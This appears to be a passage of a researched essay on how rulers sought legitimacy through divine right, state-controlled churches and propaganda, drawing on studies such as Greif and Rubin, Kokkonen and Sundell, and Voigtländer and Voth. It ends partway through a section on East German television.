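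French and English kings also claimed to heal scrofula, a swelling of the lymph nodes in the neck that usually comes from tuberculosis. In a 1924 study of this "royal touch", the historian Marc Bloch traced it to Robert II of France (died 1031) and Henry I of England (died 1135). He thought that Robert, whose father had founded a new dynasty, needed to strengthen his claim, and that Henry copied him. The swellings can subside without treatment, so some people recovered after the king touched them. Bloch doubted that any king had cured anyone, and called the belief a collective error.

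Many people wrongly believed that a king's touch could heal the sick. Medieval English kings touched between several hundred and more than a thousand people a year, some of whom had travelled hundreds of kilometres. Charles II touched tens of thousands after 1660. Louis XV touched more than 2,000 people in 1722, and Louis XVI touched 2,400 shortly after his coronation in 1775. These crowds are imperfect evidence that people accepted the king's right to rule, because many of the sick also received money, and a desperate person might try a remedy without having much faith in it.

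In England, William III refused to touch the sick. Queen Anne revived the practice and last performed it in April 1714, and her Hanoverian successors did not continue it. In France, Charles X touched just over a hundred people in 1825, and no European king did so again.

### How the Tudors strengthened Parliament

England's Tudor monarchs, who reigned from 1485 to 1603, mostly had weak hereditary claims. Henry VII won the crown in battle and spent more than twenty years fighting off pretenders. His successors included a child and the first two queens to rule England. Greif and Rubin argue that this weakness explains why the Tudors worked so hard to win endorsements.

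Henry VII turned first to the pope, who in 1486 confirmed his right to the throne and threatened to excommunicate anyone who disobeyed the king. Parish churches received an English translation of the pope's declaration. In return, the Tudors gave senior clergy a say in government. Clergymen held the offices of Lord Chancellor and Keeper of the Privy Seal continuously until 1529.

The bargain collapsed when the pope would not annul Henry VIII's marriage to Catherine of Aragon. Henry broke with Rome and made himself head of the English church. His bishops now depended on him, so their endorsement could not replace the pope's. He turned to Parliament, which he could summon and dismiss but not reliably control. Acts of Parliament now took effect explicitly by the joint authority of the king, Lords and Commons. After 1529 Parliament passed about 31 acts a year, up from fewer than eight, and it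 dealt with new matters such as religion and the royal succession. The Tudors also gave seats to many more towns.

Henry VIII is an awkward case for this theory because he did much to build up Parliament, even though he was the adult son of the previous king and had the best hereditary claim of any Tudor. Greif and Rubin can reply that a king with a secure title may still need endorsement for a particular policy, and that defying the pope needed it more than most. The rise in legislation is weaker evidence than it looks, since reorganising a national church would have required many new laws in any case.

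The Stuarts, who took the throne in 1603, had stronger claims by birth and needed Parliament's help less. They preferred divine right, which would not require them to share power. But by then people expected Parliament to approve taxes and major laws. Parliament had passed between two and six public acts for every ten days it sat under the Tudors after the break with Rome, but at most about one under the Stuarts before 1689.

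The share of new families in the House of Commons peaked during and after the Reformation, and fell after the wars of the seventeenth century. Greif and Rubin use this pattern to dispute the view, held by many scholars, that Parliament owed its eventual supremacy to its military victories in those wars. If war had created Parliament's power, they argue, new families should have rushed to join the Commons afterward.

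### Why kings fell anyway

Three kings who claimed to rule by divine right lost their thrones in revolutions. Charles I lost a civil war, and a court that Parliament had created sentenced him to death in 1649. James II fled in 1688 when William of Orange invaded. Louis XVI lost much of his power in 1789, was deposed in 1792 and was executed in 1793.

A loss of belief in the doctrine does not explain its failure in England well. When Parliament raised an army in 1642, it claimed to be defending the king's authority against his bad advisers, which would have been pointless if nobody respected that authority. After Charles I's execution, people credited handkerchiefs soaked in his blood with healing powers, and eleven years later Parliament restored his son. Even in 1689, Parliament declared that James II had "abdicated", which spared its members from saying that they had overthrown a king.

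Loss of belief explains more of divine right's failure in France. Many intellectuals had mocked the idea that the king's touch could heal the sick, and in August 1789 the National Assembly declared that sovereignty lay in the nation. But the crowds who came for the king's touch in 1775 suggest that this scepticism was less common among the sick poor, and most of the petitions that French communities drew up in early 1789 still professed loyalty to the king.

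Some clergy turned against the king in all three cases. Charles I provoked a rebellion in Scotland by trying to impose uniform worship on its churches. In 1688, seven English bishops refused to have James II's declaration of religious toleration read in their churches. James prosecuted them, but a jury acquitted them. The bishops owed their positions to the crown and had preached obedience to it, so their refusal did more harm than an old enemy's would have. The Scottish and English clergy resisted because of their faith. In June 1789, many French parish priests joined the commoners' assembly.

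The need for money explains two of the three cases. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, partly by reviving fees that had medieval precedents but many people considered illegitimate. He had to summon Parliament when he needed money to fight the Scots. Louis XVI, who was deep in debt, summoned the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. James II, however, had an ample income when he fell.

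Each king suffered a military failure. Charles lost his war, some of James's senior officers deserted to William, and in July 1789 French soldiers joined the crowd that stormed the Bastille. A king whose soldiers keep fighting and winning rarely falls, so military failure is only a partial explanation. It doesn't explain why so many armed people were willing to abandon or oppose a sacred king.

Subjects may have stopped obeying their kings partly because they had someone else to obey, the kind of organised alternative that Przeworski thought so dangerous to a regime. Divine right gave them a clear reason to reject an ordinary rebel. It was less help against a lawful assembly that the king had summoned, as Charles I did in 1640 and Louis XVI in 1789. No king had summoned William of Orange, but his wife was royal, leading Englishmen had invited him, and Parliament then offered the couple the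 crown.

### What kept dynasties in power

A dynasty can last much longer than the doctrine that justifies it. The Capetians and their branches ruled France from 987 to 1792, for about six of those eight centuries without the full doctrine of divine right. Britain still has a monarchy, though few people there now think opposing the monarch is a sin.

Succession rules also helped keep monarchs in power. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) compared three of these rules, using data on how 961 monarchs in 42 European states left office between 1000 and 1800.

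| Rule | Usual heir | Monarchs | Share that domestic rivals removed | Average reign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years |
| Election | Someone the elite chooses, usually from the royal family | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years |
| Agnatic seniority | Ruler's eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years |

Religious approval is unlikely to explain these differences, because monarchs typically had it under all three rules. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that primogeniture solved two problems. First, without a clear heir, followers cannot expect any reward for loyalty after the ruler dies, so they start preparing for a struggle. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how such struggles caused civil and international wars. Second, a clear heir benefits from the ruler's death and may try to hasten it. A young son has less reason to do this than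 a brother close to the ruler's age, because he can wait longer for the throne.

Kokkonen and Sundell compared monarchs within states that changed their succession rules and found that, at any given point in a reign, the risk of removal was about 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. This rules out permanent differences between countries as the explanation, but kings may have been able to introduce primogeniture because they were already growing stronger. A later book on 27 monarchies, which Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises, also links primogeniture to fewer civil wars and longer dynasties.

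Elites carried out nearly all the removals of kings. Kokkonen and Sundell found only three possible exceptions, including the revolutions of 1688 and 1789. Sermons on obedience therefore mostly reached people who were unlikely to remove a king themselves, although their support could help a nobleman who wanted to. A predictable succession gave noblemen a selfish reason to stay loyal, whatever their religious beliefs.

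### Religion and autocracy today

Many rulers outside Europe also claimed divine backing. Bentzen and Gokmen (2022), in *The power of religion*, looked for the effects of such claims around the world. They had no direct data on how often rulers had made them, so they inferred where the claims were likely from rulers' incentives. A ruler at the top of an unequal society needs a god's support more than the leader of a band of equals does, and only a god who punishes wrongdoing can offer much support.

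They tested this with ethnographers' records of 1,265 pre-industrial societies. Each society received a score from 0 to 1 for how far its people believed in a high god who intervened in human life and cared about morality. Societies with class or wealth divisions scored 0.11 higher than others in the same language group, about 30 percent of the average score.

Belief in moralising gods might itself have produced large, unequal societies. To separate cause from effect, Bentzen and Gokmen identified places where farming required irrigation, using data on soil and climate, which religion does not affect. Whoever controlled the water in these places could control the farmers. Farming societies there were more likely to believe in moralising gods, but only if they were unequal.

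Bentzen and Gokmen then compared 176 modern countries. Those with a history of belief in moralising gods have more religious laws, such as blasphemy laws and religious rules on inheritance. They are also more autocratic, and their people are more religious. About half of the link with religious laws remains after accounting for Muslim-majority countries.

None of this shows that any particular ruler promoted a god for political reasons. Moralising gods might have appealed to people in unequal societies for other reasons, perhaps because they promised to punish the powerful. But the link between old beliefs and present laws is weaker where colonisation disrupted the power structure, as one would expect if local rulers had been maintaining it.

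## What did rulers gain and lose by controlling a church?

Some clergy turned against Charles I, James II and Louis XVI, and other rulers have tried to prevent this by running the church themselves. A state-run church is much less likely to preach rebellion. But its support may also persuade fewer people, and in 1917 Russia's state church did nothing to save the tsar.

### How a state controls a church

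Governments usually start with appointments, because a bishop who owes his post to the ruler has good reason to please him and can choose obedient priests. Paying the clergy gives the ruler similar influence over ordinary priests. A government can also license religious texts to suppress awkward interpretations, and write or approve the weekly sermon. None of this works well if believers can worship elsewhere, so governments often ban rival congregations.

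Peter the Great left the office of patriarch, the single head of the Russian Orthodox Church, vacant for two decades and abolished it in 1721. He replaced it with a committee, the Holy Synod, which governed the church until 1917. The tsar chose its members, and a lay official called the chief procurator supervised them. Peter also ordered priests to report any plot against the ruler they heard about in confession. This made every parish priest a possible informer, so people with grievances had a reason not to confide in their priests.

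Turkey is officially secular, but a state agency runs most of its mosques. Seufert (2020), in *The changing nature of the Turkish State Authority for Religious Affairs*, explains that the republic's founders thought Islam could unite the nation but might also hold back progress. In 1924 they set up the Directorate of Religious Affairs, or Diyanet, both to use religion and to restrain religious opposition. It had 140,859 staff in 2023 and a budget of about $3.3 billion for 2025, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s religious authority granted power to censor, destroy ‘improper’ Quran translations*. The Diyanet also oversees sermons in more than 80,000 mosques.

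In 2025 the Diyanet gained power over translations of the Quran. A government institution can ask the Diyanet's High Council of Religious Affairs to review a translation or commentary. If the council finds the text contrary to the fundamental principles of Islam, it can stop distribution and recall and destroy existing copies, though it needs a court order to block a text online. Publishers have two weeks to object, but an objection does not delay the destruction. Turkey's Constitutional Court had annulled a similar power in December 2023, but the governing party voted it back into law. The theologian Mustafa İslamoğlu objected that no interpretation can replace the original text, so the state should not impose one and ban the others.

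China's government supervises official churches and tries to close the rest. Since 2016 it has pursued the "sinicization" of religion, which requires religious groups to align their customs and teaching with Chinese culture and Communist Party ideology. In January 2026 the two official Protestant bodies issued a code of conduct for clergy. ChinaAid's *Beijing Tightens Restrictions on Christian Clergy* (2026), an account by a Christian advocacy group, reports that the code has four criteria for judging clergy and ranks political reliability first. Clergy must support the party's leadership and look for doctrines that favour social harmony. Those who break the rules can lose their clerical status through an "exit mechanism".

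Catholic bishops are a harder case, because Catholics expect the pope to choose them. Under a 2018 agreement with the Vatican, Beijing proposes each new bishop and the pope can veto him. The pope has never done so, according to JURIST's *China authorities pressure ‘underground’ Catholic groups to join state-controlled church*. At least ten Vatican-approved bishops are being detained indefinitely for refusing to join the official church. Since December 2025, Catholic clergy have also had to hand in their passports and apply 30 days ahead to travel.

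Human Rights Watch (2026) describes similar pressure on unofficial Protestant churches. Since January 2026, police have been able to detain people for 5 to 15 days for "illegal religious activities". One prefecture in Yunnan lists 35 kinds, including ceremonies in private homes and sermons by livestream. Chengdu pays informants up to 800 yuan, about $120. These accounts come from critics of the government and don't show how many people worship outside the official churches, but the payments suggest that more than a few people are unhappy with the church the government approved.

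### What a ruler could gain

The Ottoman sultans gained legitimacy and revenue from their clergy. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) describes how the sultans brought Muslim scholars into a state hierarchy under a chief jurisconsult, whom the sultan appointed. Preachers delivered the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. Scholars could also raise his revenue directly, because they interpreted the religious law on taxes. When asked whether a tithe had to be one tenth, the sixteenth-century chief jurisconsult Ebussuud ruled that it could be as much as half, depending on what the land could support. A farmer who accepted this ruling lost his best religious argument against a higher tax.

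But a religious leader who could calm a crowd could also rouse it against the ruler. *Revolt on the Nile* (Chaney 2013) studies this danger in medieval Egypt, where the harvest suffered if the Nile's annual flood was too low or too high. The flood depended on distant rainfall that no ruler or cleric could affect, so bad years came more or less at random. Chaney used centuries of records to compare them with ordinary years. In bad years, rulers were less likely to replace the country's highest religious authority, and spending on religious buildings rose relative to other construction.

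Chaney's explanation is that hungry people were readier to revolt and this official could have coordinated them. Chaney found more mentions of unrest in those years but no rise in a measure of popular religiosity, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that hunger made everyone more devout. The ruler could dismiss the official but was most reluctant to do so when a revolt was most likely, so control over appointments evidently did not stop the clergy from being a threat.

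### The cost of protecting the clergy

A ruler who depends on the clergy may have to protect them from competition, even if this hurts the economy. Coşgel and colleagues think this explains why the Ottomans took so long to print books in Arabic script, the script of Ottoman Turkish. Europe had more than 110 presses by 1480, about thirty years after Gutenberg began printing. The first officially approved Ottoman press for Arabic script published its first book in 1729. Muslim scholars taught largely by word of mouth, and cheap books would have weakened their control over religious knowledge, making their support less valuable to the sultan.

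Coşgel and colleagues put this reasoning into a model, in which the ruler's revenue is:

β₀ × S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

Here S₀ is the surplus that society produces without the new technology, and β₀ sets the share of it that the ruler can collect. θ measures how productively people are allowed to use the technology, and θ = 1 means they cannot use it at all. γ measures the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy. If γ is negative, wider use makes people less willing to pay taxes, so the ruler gets a smaller share of a larger surplus.

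The table gives an example with invented values, in which revenue without a press is 100 and a free press would triple the surplus.

| Damage to legitimacy | No press (θ = 1) | Restricted press (θ = 2) | Free press (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (γ = −0.2) | 100 | 164 | 201 |
| Moderate (γ = −0.5) | 100 | 121 | 110 |
| Severe (γ = −1.5) | 100 | 45 | 15 |

The first ruler should allow printing, the second should restrict it and the third should ban it, even though a ban makes the country poorer. Coşgel and colleagues place European rulers close to the first, because when printing arrived they already relied less on the Church for legitimacy, and universities had ended the Church's monopoly on producing books.

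The theory also explains some things that plain conservatism does not. The sultans let Jews set up a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians in the 1560s, as long as they did not print in Arabic characters. Ottoman troops began using firearms within a few decades of first encountering them in the 1380s, and guns helped the sultan collect taxes without weakening his clergy. By the eighteenth century, leading families had turned the top of the religious hierarchy into something like a hereditary aristocracy. Half of the 58 chief jurisconsults appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from 11 families. The clergy's reputation had fallen and local notables had become a rival source of support, so the sultan had less to lose from printing.

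However, the sultans may never have banned printing. Histories often mention edicts of 1485 and 1515, but nobody has found either one. Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) disputes the clergy's supposed hostility to printing, with evidence that some clerics helped the press.

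Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge the doubts about the edicts but argue that some severe restriction existed, because the printer İbrahim Müteferrika had to ask for permission in the 1720s and the edict granting it describes printing as previously hidden. Weak demand could explain much of the delay instead. Only 2 or 3 percent of Ottoman subjects could read even around 1800, and the approved presses published just 33 books in the eighteenth century. But until 1802 the sultan barred those presses from printing on religious subjects, where demand was probably highest. The evidence is therefore much better for restrictions after 1726 than for a ban before then.

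### How much should an endorsement persuade anyone?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new king is the rightful one. An independent clergy would endorse a rightful king 90 percent of the time and a usurper 30 percent of the time, since clergy make mistakes and take bribes. Out of 100 such kings, 50 would be rightful and 45 of those would get an endorsement, as would 15 of the 50 usurpers. So 45 of the 60 endorsed kings are rightful, and hearing an endorsement should raise the listener's belief from 50 to 75 percent. This is Bayes' rule:

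P(rightful | endorsed) = P(endorsed | rightful) × P(rightful) ÷ P(endorsed) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ 0.6 = 0.75

If the clergy cannot refuse, they endorse all 100 kings, so the listener learns nothing from their endorsement. The table also includes a dependent clergy, who could refuse but rarely dare to.

| Clergy | Endorse a rightful king | Endorse a usurper | Belief after endorsement | Belief after refusal |
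|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Dependent | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Captured | 100% | 100% | 50% | Cannot happen |

In this example, a dependent clergy can hurt the ruler much more than it can help him. Their praise raises the listener's belief by two points, while a refusal would lower it by 41. This is why the seven bishops' refusal hurt James II so much.

Whether a ruler should capture the clergy depends on how much support he already has. If the listener thinks the king is 50 percent likely to be rightful and will obey at 40 percent, the king already has enough support. An independent clergy could only reduce it, so he should capture them. If the listener needs to be 60 percent sure, a captured clergy is useless, and even a usurper would do better with an independent clergy, which has a 30 percent chance of endorsing him. This fits Greif and Rubin's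 prediction that secure rulers prefer weak legitimating agents while insecure ones put up with strong ones.

A ruler can gain even more by controlling the clergy in secret. A listener who wrongly thinks the captured clergy are independent will move to 75 percent, and one who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they are captured will move to 59 percent. China's Protestant code gives up this advantage by openly putting political reliability first. The same calculation applies to a chatbot that a ruler can edit at will.

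Real congregations do not reason this neatly. A child who hears one doctrine every week may never ask whether the priest could have preached another. A priest under the king's control can still offer arguments that listeners find convincing. Even an endorsement that persuades nobody can discourage opposition, because it shows the congregation that the king's opponents do not control the pulpit.

Listeners may also judge a state-controlled clergy by what they think of the government that controls it. Turkey's Diyanet pays the imams of Germany's largest mosque association. Seufert writes that German authorities valued this connection in the 1980s because they regarded Turkey as a secular state with a moderate form of Islam. After the failed Turkish coup of 2016, German prosecutors accused 19 of the imams of spying on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whom Ankara blamed for the coup.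 Ankara had financed the imams all along, but as German opinion of Ankara changed, German politicians began to demand that the association become more independent.

### Does state control weaken faith?

A church also has to keep its congregation to be of much use to a ruler. Adam Smith argued that a church with a state monopoly would serve people badly and they would lose interest. The sociologist Rodney Stark, the economist Laurence Iannaccone and others later developed this into the religious-market theory. On their account, priests with guaranteed salaries have little reason to win people over, and a single church cannot suit both people who want strict discipline and people who want a more relaxed church. Competing churches would work harder and offer more variety, so more people would attend.

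The evidence supports only part of this. *Which Countries Have State Religions?* (Barro and McCleary, 2005) summarises earlier research in which Barro and McCleary compared religious belief and participation across countries. Both were higher in countries with a state religion, after controlling for government regulation of religion. Both were lower where the government regulated religion, which they measured by whether it appointed or approved religious leaders. They suggest that subsidies explain the higher belief and participation in countries with a state religion, since a state that pays for churches and priests makes it easier to worship.

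If they are right, a ruler can raise church attendance by paying the clergy but will lower it somewhat by choosing them. The comparison can't fully establish this, because a devout population may also demand a state religion. Poland also complicates the theory. Its Catholic Church had little religious competition under communism but kept a devoted following as a base of opposition, which suggests that independence from the state can matter more than competition between churches.

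Rulers have also tended to adopt religions that were already popular. Barro and McCleary measured religious concentration as the chance that two randomly chosen people both belong to a country's largest religion. Countries where this chance was 28 percentage points higher, a typical difference, were 19 points more likely to have a state religion. To check that state religions were not simply creating their own followers, they predicted modern concentration from 1900 figures, and the link did not weaken. It is probably much easier for a ruler to curate a religion that people already follow.

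### How long state religions lasted

State religions became less common during the twentieth century, though all the net decline came before 1970. Barro and McCleary counted them in 111 of 188 countries in 1900, 73 of 189 in 1970 and 75 of 188 in 2000. Where a modern country did not yet exist, they used the arrangements of whoever ruled the territory. The counts depend on some debatable judgements, such as classifying Catholicism as Spain's state religion in 2000 although the constitution no longer named one.

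Of the 111 countries with a state religion in 1900, 58 still had one in both 1970 and 2000. Another 29 had dropped theirs by 1970 and did not restore it, and 12 dropped theirs between 1970 and 2000. The remaining 12, all formerly part of the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, lost theirs under communism and had one again by 2000.

Four of those twelve re-established a state religion, but a different one. Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had Orthodox Christianity as their state religion under the tsars and Islam by 2000. Indonesia likewise dropped the Dutch Reformed Church of its colonial rulers. In all five countries, most people had never joined the official church, and its official status did not outlast the empire that imposed it.

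State religions tended to last where regimes did. Barro and McCleary looked separately at countries that had become independent, split from a larger state, or adopted or abandoned communism since 1900. In these countries, having a state religion in 1900 raised the chance of having one in 2000 by about 32 percentage points, other things being equal. In countries without such upheaval, it raised the chance by 72 points. The pattern does not show that the religion kept the regime in power, because a stable regime may have had no reason to change its church.

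### What the Russian church did for the tsar

The Holy Synod had served the tsars for almost two centuries, but it did not help Nicholas II when he most needed it. In late February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, strikes and demonstrations spread through the capital and soldiers of the garrison joined them. The chief procurator, Nikolai Raev, and his deputy urged the Synod to support the monarchy, according to *How the Orthodox Church supported the overthrow of the monarchy* (2020). On 27 February the Synod rejected Raev's proposal to condemn the revolution, according to *The Russian Orthodox Church and the Provisional Government* (2018). Nicholas abdicated three days later. The Synod soon removed him from public prayers and told believers to support the new Provisional Government.

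Historians disagree about why. *The Holy Synod of the russian orthodox church* counts the Synod's members among the forces in the movement against the monarchy. Some historians think the bishops resented state control and hoped that a new government would let the church run itself. The bishops may also have been wary of joining a losing side, since the garrison was already defecting. Resentment probably played some part, because the church quickly used its freedom to undo Peter's system. A church council in 1917 and 1918 restored the office of patriarch.

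Among the clergy below them, some rural priests stayed loyal and would not even admit that the tsar had abdicated, while many others backed the revolution, according to EBSCO's *Bolsheviks Suppress the Russian Orthodox Church*. *Moscow's Diocesan Revolution* (Scarborough, 2019) describes a general revolt within the church against its own authorities in the following months. The Synod might therefore have changed few minds even if it had condemned the revolution. Many churchgoers had also lost respect for their priests. *Popular Religiosity and Images of the Priesthood during the First World War* (Aksenov, 2019) reports hostile descriptions of the clergy in ordinary people's wartime letters and a wave of "dechurching".

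State control had also made it hard for the tsars to foresee this. In Barro and McCleary's figures for 1900, 76 percent of Russians belonged to the Orthodox Church and nearly all had some religion. But leaving the Orthodox Church was illegal until 1905, so many nominal members may have had little faith. By 1970, after half a century of communist rule, 28 percent were Orthodox and 52 percent had no religion.

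The Orthodox share had recovered to 50 percent by 2000, but The Pillar's *Survey* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of Russia's Orthodox Christians take communion monthly, up from 2 percent in 2011. Elena Prutskova, a sociologist of religion, attributes this pattern to a small committed core within a much larger group who see the church as part of their ethnic identity.

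## Did propaganda ministries change what people believed?

Twentieth-century dictatorships controlled radio stations, newspapers and schools, so they could reach people who never listened to a sermon. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each built a large organisation to coordinate what the public heard. The Nazi party's quick rise and cheering crowds do not by themselves show that its propaganda worked, because people also vote for a party when they are out of work and cheer when they fear the police. Historians long assumed that it did work, but researchers have since tried to isolate the effect of propaganda, usually by comparing places or age groups that received different amounts of it for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

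### Who ran the propaganda

Joseph Goebbels took charge of the new Reich Ministry of Public Enlightenment and Propaganda in March 1933, six weeks after Hitler became chancellor. The ministry ran all broadcasting and supervised film and theatre. Its officials gave journalists daily instructions on what to report and how, and a law of October 1933 made editors answer to the state instead of their publishers. Anyone who wanted to work as a writer, musician or actor had to belong to one of the chambers that Goebbels controlled. The chambers excluded Jews and could end a member's career by expelling them.

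As propaganda minister, Goebbels controlled only part of Nazi propaganda. He shared control of the press with two rivals in the party, Otto Dietrich and Max Amann. His ministry also did not run the institutions that taught Nazi ideas to children. Bernhard Rust's education ministry oversaw the schools, and Baldur von Schirach led the Hitler Youth.

In the Soviet Union the Communist Party did this work itself, through a Department for Agitation and Propaganda that its Central Committee set up in 1920. To the party, propaganda meant explaining many ideas to a few people, such as party members in a study circle, while agitation meant getting one or two simple ideas across to a crowd. Agitators gave talks in factories and read newspapers aloud on farms. Regional and district committees had their own agitation sections, so a change of policy in Moscow could quickly reach a workshop in Siberia.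 A censorship office, Glavlit, checked books and newspapers before publication. The Soviet system also lasted about seventy years, compared with twelve for the German one.

### Did Hitler's speeches win votes?

Hitler's election campaigns seem like an excellent chance to see propaganda convert adults. He was a famous speaker, campaigned far more than his rivals, and used loudspeakers and, from April 1932, an aircraft. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) counted 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted a ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933, and estimated total attendance at 4.5 million or more. The Nazi vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932.

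Simply comparing the places Hitler visited with the rest would be misleading, because he chose where to go. He preferred populous areas, for instance, where the Nazis tended to do worse. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties was to receive a visit, using its population, its earlier votes, its distance from an airfield and several other facts. They matched each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, leaving out places close to a rally because people there might have attended. Then they compared the changes in the vote, a method called difference-in-differences:

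effect of a visit = change in visited counties − change in matched unvisited counties

Suppose the Nazi vote share rose from 10 to 25 percent in the visited counties and from 8 to 22.5 percent in the others. The estimated effect of the visits is 15 − 14.5, or half a percentage point, even though the party more than doubled its share in both groups.

Most of the estimates were within one percentage point of zero, and few were distinguishable from chance. Visits appear to have slightly reduced the Nazi vote between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its largest gains. Bigger rallies were no more effective than smaller ones, though attendance ranged from 400 to about 100,000.

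The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. IFLScience, a popular science site, puts the effect of these appearances at one or two percentage points in the places he visited. That was far too small to change the result, since Hindenburg had led by 49.5 to 30.1 percent in the first round.

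In 1930 the rallies may have worked by frightening people away from voting. Turnout in visited areas was about 2.4 percentage points lower than the comparison would predict. The drop seems to have hurt the Communists most, while the Nazi share of eligible voters hardly changed. Selb and Munzert connect this with the violence that often accompanied Nazi events. If so, anyone looking only at shares of the votes cast would have mistaken intimidation for persuasion.

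The method cannot detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If newspaper reports of the speeches had won votes equally across Germany, visited and unvisited counties would have shifted by the same amount. Selb and Munzert think this unlikely, because the Nazis' own paper had few readers and radio coverage was mostly hostile. The speeches may also have brought in money or new members. Hitler was still competing for power during nearly all of this period, so the result is weak evidence of what he could do once he had silenced his opponents.

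### Radio before and after January 1933

The German government controlled radio both before and after Hitler took office, so the two periods can be compared. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) predicted signal strength in each area from the way radio waves weaken as they travel. Some towns had poor reception because of geography, not politics, which made them a useful comparison for towns with clear reception.

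Under the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Nazi rule, the government began broadcasting political news that favoured itself, and the Nazi vote then grew more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same transmitters carried Nazi broadcasts, and by the election of 5 March access to radio was helping the Nazis. This reversal is strong evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered. If radio listeners had disliked the Nazis only because they were richer or more urban, they should still have disliked them in March.

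Radio also helped the Nazis recruit party members, and later it encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews. But its effect depended on what listeners already thought. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and they reduced support for the Nazi message in places with little such history.

So broadcasts could influence adults within five weeks. However, the campaign of early 1933 was not a fair test of persuasion, because the government was also closing opposition newspapers and arresting Communists. Police terror alone would not explain why votes changed more where reception was better. But broadcasts can change minds, frighten opponents or make victory seem inevitable, and votes do not show which of these happened.

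### What children learned

Children who went to school under the Nazis heard the regime's ideas for years, at an age when they had little to compare them with. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to test how long these ideas lasted. The surveys asked Germans seven questions about Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world and how they would feel about a Jewish neighbour. Voigtländer and Voth classed people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions.

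About 4 percent of Germans met this definition, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s. The 1930s group was also more than twice as likely to qualify as people born in the 1920s, so the difference can't be explained by the fact that people born earlier are generally more antisemitic. After accounting for education and other characteristics, the gap between the 1930s group and everyone else was 5.8 percentage points.

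People born in the 1920s, who were also at school under the Nazis, gave more hostile answers than usual on average. The women included more committed antisemites than usual, but the men did not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men had died. Many had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and fewer men of that generation survived in towns with more antisemitic activity.

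Local history mattered as well. Parties with an exclusively antisemitic programme had competed in German elections from the 1890s, and Voigtländer and Voth used their share of the vote between 1890 and 1912 to measure older prejudice. Their estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the share of committed antisemites by:

4.3 + 0.4 × *V* percentage points

Here *V* is the percentage of the vote that these parties had won in the area. The increase was therefore about 4.3 points where they had won nothing and about 8.3 points where they had won 10 percent. Goebbels thought propaganda could work only if it broadly matched what people already believed. The formula partly supports him, but it also suggests that the regime made converts among children in places with no record of voting for antisemites.

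Voigtländer and Voth attribute most of this to schools and youth organisations. They found that the number of radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its children born in the 1930s became. They argue by elimination because every child went to school, which left no unschooled group for comparison. Parents could also have played a part. A father who had kept his prejudices to himself in 1928 could voice them at home in 1938, and towns with a history of antisemitic voting would have had more such fathers. The youngest of the 1930s group were six when the war ended, so much of what they learned may have come from home.

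The attitudes also spread to people too young to have been taught by the Nazis. In places where the 1930s generation was especially antisemitic, people born after 1945 were also more antisemitic, even those born after 1975. The difference was larger than the old election results would predict.

### Forty years of communism in East Germany

The division of Germany after the Second World War gave communist propaganda much longer to work. It was also close to an experiment, because the border followed lines the occupying powers had agreed on, not what the people on each side wanted. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990. East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and a large role for the state, even after accounting for their having more to gain from it. The difference was largest among older people,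 who had lived under communism longest.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the preferences of East and West Germans would take one or two generations to converge, which now looks optimistic. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that the gap still existed 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. Some of the people they studied were born after East Germany ceased to exist and had apparently picked up their preferences from their parents.

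None of this proves that propaganda was responsible. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* reports that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln recognised that the difference could come from either indoctrination, such as lessons on the virtues of communism, or getting used to a state that provided a great deal. Someone who had always had a state nursery and a guaranteed job might want to keep them even if they had forgotten those lessons.

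Forty years of official messages apparently left many East Germans with the Communist Party's belief in a generous welfare state but little loyalty to the party. In March 1990, in the country's first free election, the renamed party won only about a sixth of the vote, and the winning alliance promised rapid reunification.

West German television also unintentionally helped the East German regime. Most East Germans could watch it, but people around Dresden could not, because they lived in a valley too far from the transmitters. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared these two groups using surveys from 1988 and 1989. In these surveys, a state institute asked young people whether they felt attached to East Germany, whether they were convinced of Marxism-Leninism and whether they agreed with how the government exercised power.

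Since not everyone with reception watched, comparing Dresden with other areas understates the effect on an actual viewer. In its simplest form, the correction is:

effect of watching = difference in satisfaction between areas ÷ difference in the share who watch

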